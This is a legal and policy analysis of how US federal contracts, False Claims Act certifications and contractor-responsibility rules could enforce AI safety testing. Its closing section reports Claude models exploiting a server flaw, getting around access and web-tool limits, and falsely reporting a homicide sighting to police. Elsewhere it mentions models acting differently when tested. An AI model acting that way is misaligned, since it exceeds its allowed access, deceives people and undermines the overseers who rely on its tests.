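The First Amendment limits conditions that affect speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that organisations receiving federal funds to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court accepted that Congress could choose which activities to fund and prevent recipients from spending the money on others. But it found that the requirement made recipients adopt the government's view as their own, including when they spoke outside the programme and with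 private money.

Most safety practices are easier to defend than that requirement. Keeping model weights on a secure network and running a test are mainly conduct rather than speech. The legal risk grows if the government tells a developer to endorse its view of AI danger, or decides what the developer's public chatbot may say about political subjects. A requirement to publish safety findings falls in between, and courts might judge it more strictly than a requirement to report confidentially to the agency.

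A condition that does not involve speech may still be unlawful if the agency cannot explain its relevance. HR Law Watch's *Two Recent Court Decisions Shape the Trump Administration's DEI Executive Orders* (2026) describes a ruling against grant conditions that had "no apparent relationship" to the programmes they were attached to. The ruling protected only the organisations that sued, and it concerned grants, not contracts. But a developer could make the same objection to a rule about models unrelated to its federal work.

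### Did equal employment conditions change companies?

The best evidence on whether conditions like these work comes from Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965. The order prohibited contractors from discriminating and required them to take "affirmative action", meaning active steps towards equal employment. Companies with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan with hiring goals. The duties generally covered the whole workforce, including employees who did no government work. A dedicated office in the Labor Department reviewed companies' records and could seek to exclude those that refused to comply from federal contracts.

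President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14173. A court temporarily blocked other parts of the new order, but Littler's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration's Broad Attack on DEI* notes that the injunction did not affect the revocation.

Large private employers had to report their workforce by race, sex and type of job each year, whether or not they were contractors, so economists could compare contractors with other firms. Jonathan Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* (1984) covered more than 68,000 workplaces and found that employment of minorities and women grew faster at contractors than at other firms between 1974 and 1980. Fidan Ana Kurtulus's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (2016) followed firms from 1973 to 2003. It found that the share of minorities and women in well-paid, skilled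 jobs grew more at contractors, but mainly before the mid-1980s and in the decade after 1991. The uneven timing suggests that the contract duty was not enough by itself and that the government's commitment to enforcing it mattered.

Simply comparing federal contractors with other companies cannot establish how much of the difference the order caused, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) avoids much of this problem by following the same workplaces over time. It compares changes at workplaces that became subject to the order in different years, then examines what happened after they stopped being contractors. Five years after a workplace first became subject to the order, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or about eight people in a workplace of 1,000.

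The share kept growing at a similar pace after a company stopped contracting. Miller attributes this partly to better methods of screening job applicants, which employers had reason to keep using once they had paid to develop them. His design cannot completely rule out the effects of other changes that happened when a company began federal work, such as a new management strategy, but it still provides much better evidence than a comparison of contractors with non-contractors.

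Researchers disagreed about how much the government's reviews increased minority employment. James Heckman and Kenneth Wolpin (1976), in *Does the Contract Compliance Program Work?*, found no effect in Chicago, whereas Leonard's later national data suggested a positive one. In *What Promises Are Worth* (1985), Leonard also found that companies usually fell well short of the goals they set, but that those that promised larger gains tended to achieve more. A developer's safety commitments might likewise have some value to a buyer, even if the developer does not fully meet them.

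These results make it plausible that an AI condition could have a modest, lasting effect, particularly where compliance requires an initial investment. A developer that builds good testing tools or a secure data centre may continue to use them after its federal contract ends. A duty to delay a dangerous model is different, because the burden recurs with every release. Safety is also harder to measure than employment. The Labor Department could compare standard workforce figures from thousands of companies, whereas a frontier developer may design its own tests and decide how to interpret the results.

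### The diversity clause of 2026

The Trump administration replaced Johnson's approach with conditions aimed at many companies' diversity programmes. Executive Order 14398, signed on 26 March 2026, led to clause 52.222-90, which combines more enforcement tools than most clauses on company conduct. It is the most complete recent model for a government that wants to change contractors' conduct quickly.

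*Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* prohibits "racially discriminatory" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) activities. It defines these as disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring, training, choosing suppliers and using the company's resources. The contractor must give the government access to its books, records and accounts so that officials can check compliance. It must also report any known or reasonably knowable subcontractor conduct that may violate the clause.

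The contractor has to include these terms in subcontracts at every tier, including those for commercial products, unless the work or delivery is outside the United States. An AI clause with the same wording would cover many developers that GSA's clause does not, because it would apply whether or not the developer handled government data.

The contractor also agrees that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which is meant to make claims under the False Claims Act easier. The accompanying changes to the FAR make breach of the clause a cause for suspension and debarment. Democracy Forward's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a brief for organisations challenging the order, points out that the new cause does not require a wilful breach or a history of poor performance. Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation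 Implementing EO 14398* (2026) explains that officials still have discretion over whether to exclude a company.

The FAR Council issued the clause on 17 April, three weeks after the order. Agencies had to start putting it into new contracts and solicitations on 24 April, and had until 24 July to make every effort to add it to existing contracts. Companies had to agree to those changes, but Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398 With FAR 52.222-90* (2026) reports that if a company refused, the contracting officer was to consider whether to terminate its contract for convenience.

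The records and reporting terms could not take effect as quickly, because the Council first needed OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the government's demands for information. Greenberg Traurig notes that agencies could still request existing records in individual investigations in the meantime. An AI clause that required regular safety reports would need to allow time for the same approval process.

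The clause reaches less conduct than its list of covered activities suggests, because its duties apply only "in connection with the performance of work under this contract". The administration's earlier order, issued in 2025, went further and required contractors to certify that they did not operate any illegal diversity programmes. Judge Adam Abelson in Maryland blocked that requirement, partly because it applied to programmes the government did not fund, according to BCLP's *Nationwide Preliminary Injunction Partially Blocks Federal DEI Executive Orders*.

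The Fourth Circuit overturned that injunction in February 2026. It held that the certification only required companies to follow existing law, and that they had no constitutional right to run illegal programmes. If officials misread the law, a company could challenge them in a specific enforcement action (Whiteford, *Employment Law Update Fourth Circuit Vacates Injunction on Anti-DEI Executive Orders*). The court accepted that the plaintiffs had standing to sue (Pillsbury, *Fourth Circuit Anti-DEI Executive Orders Likely Not Facially Unconstitutional*), but they dropped the case in June. In a separate Illinois case over the 2025 order, a judge kept an injunction for a nonprofit that trains women for skilled trades, according to Ogletree Deakins.

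Two lawsuits challenge the 2026 clause. University and minority contractor groups sued on 20 April, arguing that the order restricts protected speech and is too vague. On 14 October, Judge Abelson refused to block the order temporarily, though his ruling did not end the case (Wiessner 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). He read the order as prohibiting only intentional racial discrimination that federal law already forbids. The groups' lawyers said that, on his reading, the order covers only work on the specific contract that contains the clause.

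Nineteen states and the District of Columbia filed the other case, *Maryland v. Hegseth*, on 10 June. They object to how agencies adopted the clause. Ogletree Deakins reports that, besides making the arguments about public comment and class deviations, the states contend that the government cannot make a term material just by labelling it so. In July the states asked the court to vacate the agencies' actions. The administration has asked it to dismiss the case, which was still pending in mid-October.

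Neither case has tested whether the order as a whole is closely enough related to economy and efficiency. Greenberg Traurig found that the university groups' complaint used the Procurement Act to challenge only the materiality term, although the firm thought the order's claims about inefficiency might not satisfy the Kahn test. The groups' June motion for an injunction relied instead on free speech, vagueness and administrative law. Abelson's ruling therefore gives little support to a president who wants to impose a company-wide duty that Congress has not created.

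The diversity clause may be a weaker precedent for AI because a court can uphold it by reading it as restating existing anti-discrimination law with stronger penalties. Congress has not passed a law that requires frontier developers to test all their models or contain unreleased ones, so a judge could not narrow an AI clause in the same way without removing most of what it was meant to do.

### Two possible AI conditions

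Suppose a president orders agencies to include one of these terms in every contract for a frontier model:

- **Delivered-model condition:** the contractor must test the model it supplies for dangerous capabilities and give the agency the results before delivery.
- **All-models condition:** the contractor must test every general-purpose model it trains before using or releasing it, and must keep untested models inside controlled networks.

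The legal tests would probably apply as follows:

| Test | Delivered-model condition | All-models condition |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and efficiency | The results help the agency judge the quality and suitability of its purchase. | The government must show that the handling of other models affects its costs or supply. |
| Competition | An agency can explain the need from its planned use of the model. | The condition may exclude a bidder whose product already meets the agency's needs. |
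| Public comment | A single agency might begin with a deviation, although a costly rule should go out for comment. | A government-wide deviation would invite the objections in *Maryland v. Hegseth*. |
| Commercial terms | Developers already do similar testing, and an executive order would strengthen the case. | Customers rarely control a supplier's unreleased products, so the order would need to cover commercial contracts expressly. |
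| Free speech | There is little risk if the agency receives factual results about its purchase. | Testing and containment carry limited risk, but rules on public statements or chatbot answers could be vulnerable. |

A condition on the model delivered to the government is much more likely to survive a court challenge. It resembles an ordinary inspection requirement, and an agency can say it would use the results to decide whether to reject the model, restrict its use or ask for another safeguard.

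The government could still argue for the all-models condition. A developer may replace the delivered model during the contract, and its handling of unreleased models is evidence of how safe the replacement will be. Thieves who stole an unreleased model could also use it to attack government networks, including those that run the delivered chatbot. The discrimination cases support such reasoning about long-term costs, and Kahn allowed a condition that covered a company's whole business.

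A developer would reply that the government could use the same reasoning to regulate almost any technology company. Cyberattacks cost agencies money whether or not the company that trained the attacker's model sells to the government. The Sixth Circuit's view of the Act would favour the developer, and other courts could demand clearer permission from Congress, as they did with the vaccine mandate for contractors. A court might more readily accept a narrower duty covering models that will replace the delivered one or share its security systems, because a failure in one of those models could interrupt the agency's service.

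A statute could remove much of this uncertainty. If Congress made testing of all frontier models a condition of federal contracts, officials would not need to base the requirement on the words "economy" and "efficiency". The major questions doctrine would be much less of an obstacle, and Congress could expressly apply the condition to commercial products and subcontractors. In section 889, Congress similarly restricted contractors' use of certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even outside their federal work.

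Congress could also require frontier developers to test their models whether or not they sell to the government. A contract clause could then require compliance with that law, much as the certification before the Fourth Circuit required compliance with anti-discrimination law. A later president could not repeal the statute by executive order, although officials could enforce it less. The First Amendment would still apply to either kind of statute. Congress itself wrote the anti-prostitution condition that the Supreme Court struck down in 2013.

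## What do certifications and the False Claims Act add?

Suppose an agency's contract requires a developer to run a test, and the developer skips it. The agency can use the ordinary remedies for breach of contract. If the developer also signed a false certification that it ran the test, each invoice it then sends could make it liable under the False Claims Act.

A company can break a promise without lying, for example because its engineers run late or a supplier fails to deliver, and the government can then recover its loss but cannot punish the company. A certification is a statement about what is true now or has already happened, so the person signing it can check it first. Courts can also find fraud when a company makes a promise it never meant to keep or bills the government while concealing a breach, but the government then has to prove what the company intended or what its invoice implied.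 With a signed certification, investigators can compare a specific statement with the company's records.

Knowingly and wilfully making a false certification can also be a crime, even if the government pays nothing. Partly for that reason, a statute allows a new certification requirement in the FAR only if Congress specifically calls for it or the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy approves a written justification. A certification requirement in an agency's own procurement rules needs similar approval from the agency head.

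### What the government has to prove

Suppose that in May 2027 a developer certifies that it ran a particular hacking test on the chatbot it is about to deliver, and that the chatbot failed 95% of the tasks. But its staff had tested an earlier version. To win a False Claims Act case, the government would have to prove that there was a claim for federal money, that it was false, that the developer knew this, and that the falsehood was material.

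The claim is the easiest element to establish, because every invoice to a federal agency is one. The Act also covers a company that causes someone else to submit a false claim. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a subcontractor had supplied falsely marked electron tubes to a company with an Army contract, and the Supreme Court treated the subcontractor's liability as settled law. A developer that gives a reseller a false test report could therefore be liable directly to the government, which has no contract with the developer and so has no remedy against it for breach.

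To prove falsity, investigators would compare the version named in the certification with the version in the developer's test logs. Proving what the developer knew would be harder. Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth each satisfy the Act's knowledge requirement. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud, but it must show more than an honest mistake.

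The Supreme Court clarified this element in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Pharmacies had billed federal health programmes at their "usual and customary" prices, allegedly without counting the discounts they gave many customers. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and their reading reasonable. The Court held unanimously that this element depends on what the companies believed when they submitted the claims, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. A developer whose staff understood "the delivered model" to mean the final version could not escape liability by showing that the phrase might have covered an earlier one.

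Large companies can also argue that no single employee knew the certification was false. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC refused to let a jury find that a company knew its claim was false by combining what different employees innocently knew. If the testing team knew which version it had tested, but an executive signed the certification in good faith, the government might have to show that the executive was reckless not to ask.

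The Supreme Court's leading case on materiality is *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid as if they were qualified. The Court accepted that such half-truths can make a claim false, but it called the materiality standard "demanding". Labelling a requirement a condition of payment supports the government's case but does not settle it. Paying a claim in full while knowing of a violation is very strong evidence that the violation was not material.

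The agreed statement of materiality in the diversity clause is therefore useful evidence for the government, but it does not guarantee a finding of materiality. For AI testing, agencies' conduct would probably matter more than such a statement. If an agency rejects a model because its test results are missing, that is evidence that the results are material. A later case over a false result would be much weaker if agencies routinely accepted models without test results.

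### Employees who can sue for the government

An agency could use the chatbot for years without learning which version the developer had tested, but an engineer at the company might know on the first day. The False Claims Act lets a private person with such knowledge sue on the government's behalf, in a *qui tam* suit. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, and often much longer, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if it does not. An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the whistleblower and provide double back pay.

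Outsiders have fewer opportunities to sue, because courts generally dismiss suits based on facts already disclosed in the news or in federal reports, unless the person suing was an original source of the information. A researcher who spotted a contradiction between two of a developer's public documents would often have no case, while an employee with the unpublished logs could have a strong one. However, employees of frontier developers often own valuable stock, so their portion of a modest settlement may not make up for what they would risk by suing.

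Whistleblowers also give the Act some independence from the administration in office. That independence is limited, because the Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) that the Justice Department can intervene in a private suit and seek its dismissal, and that judges should nearly always agree. National Law Review's *New FAR Council Guidance* (2026) therefore overstates it in describing private suits over the diversity clause as enforcement that does not depend on government priorities. An administration that disliked safety requirements could end a case about them. It would have less control over suits filed after it left office, since the time limit is at least six years from the violation.

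The private right to sue also faces a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that this right violates the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers. Other courts had rejected that argument. If it prevailed nationally, the Justice Department would have to bring every case itself.

### Three times the loss, plus penalties

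A company found liable owes:

**3 × the government's loss + the number of false claims × the penalty per claim**

Each false claim carries a penalty of between $14,308 and $28,619, according to Phillips & Cohen's *False Claims Act Penalties Annual Increase for Inflation*. These amounts date from July 2025 and still apply because a government shutdown interrupted the inflation data needed to update them, as OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains.

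The loss is much harder to determine. In the Science Applications case, the company advised the nuclear regulator while concealing conflicts of interest. The trial judge told the jury to ignore the value of that advice when calculating damages, but the appeals court rejected that approach. A developer would argue that an untested chatbot still answered the agency's questions, so the loss was only the difference between what the agency paid and what the chatbot was worth.

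Suppose the agency paid $50 million in twelve monthly invoices, and compare that with a licence sold at one dollar, a price that developers have offered the government:

| Sale | Loss | Three times the loss | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million contract; the court finds the untested model worthless to the agency | $50 million | $150 million | $171,696 to $343,428 | About $150.2 million to $150.3 million |
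| $50 million contract; the untested model was worth 10% less | $5 million | $15 million | $171,696 to $343,428 | About $15.2 million to $15.3 million |
| One-dollar licence; one invoice | At most $1 | At most $3 | $14,308 to $28,619 | At most $28,622 |

The penalties hardly matter on the large contract but make up almost all of the liability on the one-dollar licence. Even if 20 agencies each paid a dollar on a separate invoice, the developer would owe at most $572,440. The potential liability depends on how much the government paid, however dangerous the false statement was. A model given away with no invoice might produce no claim.

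### Security scores that were false

Cybersecurity is the closest existing test of how this would work for AI safety, because defence contractors make statements about internal systems that their customer rarely inspects. Many defence contracts include a clause requiring the contractor to protect sensitive information using 110 controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company scores 110 if it has implemented every control and loses points for each one missing, with larger deductions for more important controls. The lowest possible score is -203.

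MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was -142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The company paid $4.6 million and admitted these facts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The whistleblower whose lawsuit led to the settlement received $851,000, or 18.5% of it. The consultant's report made the case much simpler because it set a date from which the company clearly had reason to know its score was false.

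LOGZONE, a small Navy contractor in Alabama, had given itself a perfect score of 110, as National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports. The government found the problem through its own assessment, which scored the company at -170. LOGZONE settled in June 2026 without any finding of liability, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

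Honeywell Aerospace agreed in August 2026 to pay about $2.04 million over two networks that allegedly did not meet the same NIST standard. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists $972,628 of that as restitution, so the company paid 2.1 times the restitution amount rather than three times. It admitted no liability. The whistleblower, whom GRC Report identifies as a former employee, received about $376,000 from the government's recovery, and Honeywell paid another $350,000 for her legal costs.

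These cases concerned the contractors' own networks, whereas the settlement with Illumina, which sells DNA sequencing machines, concerned its product. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold agencies machines with security weaknesses, lacked an adequate product security programme, and falsely said its software met recognised standards. Illumina paid $9.8 million. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* notes that this case also began with a whistleblower and ended without a finding of liability. The government maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A false statement about how an AI model was tested could likewise lead to liability before the model harmed anyone.

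Companies usually settle such cases, so courts have rarely decided whether poor cybersecurity is material. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne argued that it had told the government about its shortcomings and that agencies had kept awarding it contracts. A judge left the question for a jury, but the company settled for $9 million in 2022, on the second day of the trial. An AI developer could make the same argument if an agency kept buying its models after learning that it had missed tests.

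### From self-assessment to outside assessors, and back

The threat of lawsuits did not make most defence contractors secure. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the security rules, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits agencies for Congress. The Pentagon responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether companies had done what their contracts already required. In 2022 the inspector general examined ten research contractors and found violations at all of them, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

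The programme has three levels. Companies with only basic contract information assess themselves each year against 15 requirements. Most companies with more sensitive information were to hire an accredited outside organisation to examine them against the 110 NIST controls every three years. Government assessors would examine those with the most critical information. Companies at every level also had to affirm each year that they still complied, so the False Claims Act would cover their statements of compliance between inspections.

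Contracts began to require self-assessments in November 2025 and were due to require outside assessments from 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended that second phase on 13 July 2026, mainly because of the cost to small businesses. It had estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, of which about $31,000 would go to the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total cost, including better security, as high as $594,000. CSIS points out that much of this was for security measures that companies should have had since 2017. Assessors were also in short supply, with only 633 certified by late 2025 for a defence industry of about 200,000 companies.

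*Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), implemented the suspension. Contracting officers must remove the outside-assessment terms from solicitations and existing contracts, and new contracts may require only self-assessments. The 110 controls still apply, and the government still carries out some assessments itself.

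A task force reviewed the programme over the summer and autumn. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that it outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, says the options included a narrower restart of outside assessments, but the Pentagon had not approved any of them by 30 October.

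The suspension removed the independent check, but contractors still face legal risk if they make false statements. An agency can withdraw an inspection requirement through a class deviation, but the False Claims Act remains in force unless Congress repeals it. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, argue that the legal risk may grow because more now depends on what contractors say about themselves.

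The main reason for the suspension would apply much less to AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and a bill of $594,000 would be trivial for them. A shortage of qualified assessors could be just as serious, though. Contractors and inspectors also had a common standard in NIST's 110 controls, and there is no equally settled standard for dangerous AI capabilities. The cybersecurity record also suggests that an agency should not rely on certifications alone, since so many companies failed to comply despite possible liability.

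### Which AI safety statements could be proved false?

An AI developer might certify any of these statements:

| Statement | What would prove it false | What the developer could do without making it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Our models are safe." | Evidence that the signer did not believe it or had no basis for it | Release a model that many experts consider dangerous |
| "We followed our published safety framework." | Records showing that the company skipped a specific step in the framework | Follow a weak framework, or weaken it before the release |
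| "We ran this named test before deployment, and these were the results." | Test logs showing a different date, model version or result | Choose an easy test, or release the model despite a bad result |

The first statement is close to useless for enforcement because developers and their critics disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and no agreed measurement settles the matter. Courts have faced a similar problem with hospices, which must certify that patients are terminally ill. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit held that a reasonable disagreement between doctors does not make such a judgement false. Another appeals court rejected that view a year later, but even under its approach the government would have to prove knowledge. To do that, the government would probably need an internal message in which the signer admitted that the model was unsafe.

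The second statement is better, although its value depends on how the company wrote its framework, the document that sets out its tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Records can show whether the company kept a commitment to test each new model before release, but a commitment to apply "appropriate" safeguards leaves nearly as much room for judgement as the word "safe". The SuperValu ruling helps where employees understood an ambiguous commitment one way and the company's lawyers later defend a different reading. The certification also needs to identify a dated version of the framework, because the company may revise the framework between signing the contract and releasing the model.

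The third statement is the easiest to disprove. It describes a past event that should have left records, and at least one employee will know whether it is true. To be useful, it should identify the exact versions of the model and the test, the date, the settings, the number of attempts and whether the usual safeguards were switched on. It should also cover every run. Otherwise, a developer could repeat the test ten times and report only the most reassuring result. The MORSECORP and LOGZONE cases were similarly simple, because each company had reported a number and someone else had calculated a very different one.

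Even a complete and truthful certificate does not show that the test was any good. A developer may make little effort to draw out the model's abilities, or the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The False Claims Act punishes dishonesty about the result, so somebody else has to decide whether the test is adequate and which results should stop a release.

### Would liability make commitments vaguer?

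If agencies expose developers to triple damages over their published commitments, developers may make those commitments vaguer, and the public would lose information it now gets. A company's lawyers have good reason to prefer "we test regularly" to "we test every model before release", because the vaguer sentence is harder to prove false. Developers might also run fewer tests or keep poorer records so that they have less to certify.

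This is a serious objection to certifying compliance with a company's own framework, because the company writes the framework and the most specific one would carry the most risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, made it harder for them to abandon their commitments altogether but left them considerable freedom over how precise to be.

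The objection is much weaker when the government writes the certification. Defence contractors could not replace the 110 controls with a promise of "appropriate security", because their contracts specified the standard. An agency could likewise name the test and supply the form. The developer could not substitute vaguer wording, and it would lose the sale if it refused to sign.

Companies are not liable under the Act for honest mistakes, and a company that reports its own violation within 30 days and cooperates fully can owe as little as double the government's loss. Greenberg Traurig describes a $1.75 million settlement in which the government gave the military contractor ATI and its investor, Gallant, credit for coming forward. A developer cannot reliably avoid liability by running fewer tests, since the Act treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But a developer that never promised to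 run a test does not make a false statement by skipping it, so the agency has to require the test before it can rely on a certification about the results.

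## Can an agency refuse a contract because of a developer's safety record?

An agency that doubts a developer's safety practices can decline to sign a contract with it through the responsibility determination, the contracting officer's check on a company's fitness before an award. Manuel (2014) explains in *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* that responsibility, unlike price, is an attribute of the contractor rather than its bid. The determination is therefore a natural place to consider how a developer tests and contains its models. Officers have wide discretion, but under the standards their decision must relate to the contract at hand.

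### What makes a contractor responsible

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.104-1 General standards* (2026) require a company to have enough money for the work, be able to meet the delivery schedule, and have satisfactory records of performance and of "integrity and business ethics". The company must also be legally eligible for the award and have, or be able to obtain, the necessary organisation, technical skills, equipment and operational controls.

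Operational controls fit AI safety best because they can include quality assurance and safety programmes, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers only safety programmes "applicable to materials to be produced or services to be performed". An officer buying an AI agent could therefore examine how the developer stops the agent from exceeding its instructions. Weak security around an unreleased model would be a poor reason to refuse the contract, unless the same staff or systems also protected the product on offer.

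For contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000, the contracting officer must check FAPIIS, a federal database of contractor integrity. It covers matters such as terminated contracts, earlier refusals, and legal proceedings connected with federal contracts. An incident in a developer's own laboratory would not normally appear there. But Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), a comparison of the old and new FAR text, shows that officers may also draw on publications, customers and other agencies. Officers may therefore use a developer's public incident report.

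If the developer sells through a reseller, the reseller normally judges the developer's fitness. The contracting officer can judge the developer directly, by the same standards, when that serves the government's interest. If the officer finds a small reseller unfit, the Small Business Administration makes the final decision.

Agencies may buy many AI products without making a new responsibility determination. GAO, which hears protests against contract awards, has held that an official ordering from a GSA schedule contract need not repeat the determination GSA made when it awarded that contract. For an off-the-shelf chatbot, the only determination may therefore be the one GSA made, possibly years earlier.

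Review bodies rarely overturn these decisions. GAO generally dismisses a competitor's complaint that the winner was unfit, unless the winner failed a specific standard in the solicitation or the officer unreasonably ignored relevant information. When an officer refuses a company, GAO and the Court of Federal Claims consider only whether the decision was reasonable. In *Impresa Construzioni Geom. Domenico Garufi v. United States* (2001), the federal appeals court that reviews contract cases confirmed that officers have wide discretion, including over how much information they need, but it ordered that a Navy officer be questioned for approving a company without explanation despite serious doubts about its integrity.

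The paperwork also gives an officer with vague worries about a developer an incentive to let the purchase proceed. Signing the contract counts as finding the company responsible, while an officer who refuses must write and sign a statement of the grounds.

### What the overhaul changed

The FAR overhaul rewrote the rules on contractor responsibility in August 2025. The new text requires contracting officers to find a company nonresponsible if they lack "a clear indication of responsibility". It also changes the description of the standards from what a company needs "to be determined responsible" to what it must have to "demonstrate responsibility".

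David Robbins and Duc Nguyen, former debarring officials at the Air Force and the Environmental Protection Agency, argue in *Suspension And Debarment* (2025) that under this wording a company must now demonstrate its responsibility in every proposal or face refusal. They warn of an "elevated risk" of de facto debarment, in which a company loses government business without the formal process for excluding it. They also advise contractors to prepare for agencies that use responsibility as a tool of public policy.

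The legal change is smaller than Robbins and Nguyen's warning suggests. The old text also told contracting officers to refuse a company unless they had information clearly indicating that it was responsible. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) already required a contractor to "affirmatively demonstrate its responsibility". Schwabe describes the changes to Part 9 as mainly streamlining and plainer language, and Robbins and Nguyen acknowledge that a clear change in policy may not be discernible. Their concern about how officials might use the rule is still reasonable, because an administration could use the same discretion against a developer with weak safeguards or one whose safeguards it disliked.

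The overhauled text deletes the provision on special standards of responsibility and marks its place as reserved. For AI safety, this deletion may matter more than the new wording. Under the older text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), officers had to develop such standards, with help from specialists, when a purchase required them. The standards had to be stated in the solicitation and applied to every bidder. An agency buying an AI agent to manage sensitive records could have required all bidders to show experience of running such agents securely.

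The deletion does not prohibit special standards, and an agency can still put a demanding requirement in the solicitation if it can justify the effect on competition. But the contracting officer can no longer cite a FAR provision that expressly calls for special standards. Defence contracting officers have used the new text since 17 February 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) for Part 9. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that virtually all other agencies also use the overhaul's interim texts. The September 2026 proposals included Part 9.

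### Fitness, scores and past performance

A responsibility determination is pass or fail, which makes it a crude way to compare safety practices. An agency has two other ways to take a developer's record into account:

| Tool | What officials decide | Safety evidence it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility determination | Whether the company is fit to perform this contract | Serious control failures that the company has not fixed, or false statements to customers |
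| Scored evaluation factor | Which offer is better under criteria stated in the solicitation | Test results, safeguards and monitoring plans for the model on offer |
| Past-performance rating | How well the company carried out earlier contracts | Late incident notices or missing test reports under a federal contract |

Most AI safety evidence is a matter of degree, so it belongs in a scored factor. If one chatbot refuses 95% of requests for help with hacking and another refuses 80%, scoring lets the agency pay more for the safer product. A pass-or-fail judgement would require the contracting officer to approve both or declare one company unfit. But officials can score only the factors listed in the solicitation, so the agency has to decide to include safety before it sees the offers.

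Past-performance ratings provide firmer evidence, because an official who dealt with the company recorded what happened. They can count towards both the responsibility determination and the score. A company that was recently "seriously deficient in contract performance" is presumed nonresponsible unless the cause was beyond its control or it has taken appropriate corrective action. A supplier that ignores a clause on incident reporting may therefore find its next contract harder to win, which gives the clause some value after its contract ends. The ratings show little about a developer's conduct outside its government work, and a developer that has always sold through resellers may have no ratings.

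### Anthropic's October 2026 report

On 9 October 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some cases involved federal, state or local government sites. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

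IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Claude reported seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and it left the form's name and contact fields blank.

A civilian agency might want to buy two Claude products: a chatbot that summarises documents and has no web access, and an agent that fills in forms on other agencies' websites. This example leaves aside the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Anthropic.

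The performance standard would also give the officer little basis for refusing. The incidents happened during Anthropic's own evaluations and internal work, not under a federal contract, so the presumption against a deficient contractor would not apply. The integrity standard would not help much either. Claude's false statement to the police does not show that the company's managers were dishonest, and Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself. If the officer suspected a crime, the proper step would be to notify the official responsible for suspension and debarment.

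Operational controls would be a much better ground for refusal, at least for the agent. Its job would be much like the tasks in which Claude misbehaved, so the officer could reasonably infer a risk that it would submit something it shouldn't or work around an access limit. The officer could ask for tests of the same model version, with the tools and permissions the agency planned to use. If Anthropic could not supply convincing evidence, the officer could refuse without proving that the agent would cause harm, because the company has to show that it is fit. The same reasoning would not justify refusing the chatbot, because it could not reach a website.

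Several facts would count in the company's favour. It notified each affected agency, briefed the White House, and cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). It had already changed its containment and monitoring after more serious incidents (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026), and planned an independent review with the evaluator METR. The FAR's rule on corrective action concerns deficient contract performance, but an officer could sensibly apply the same reasoning here.

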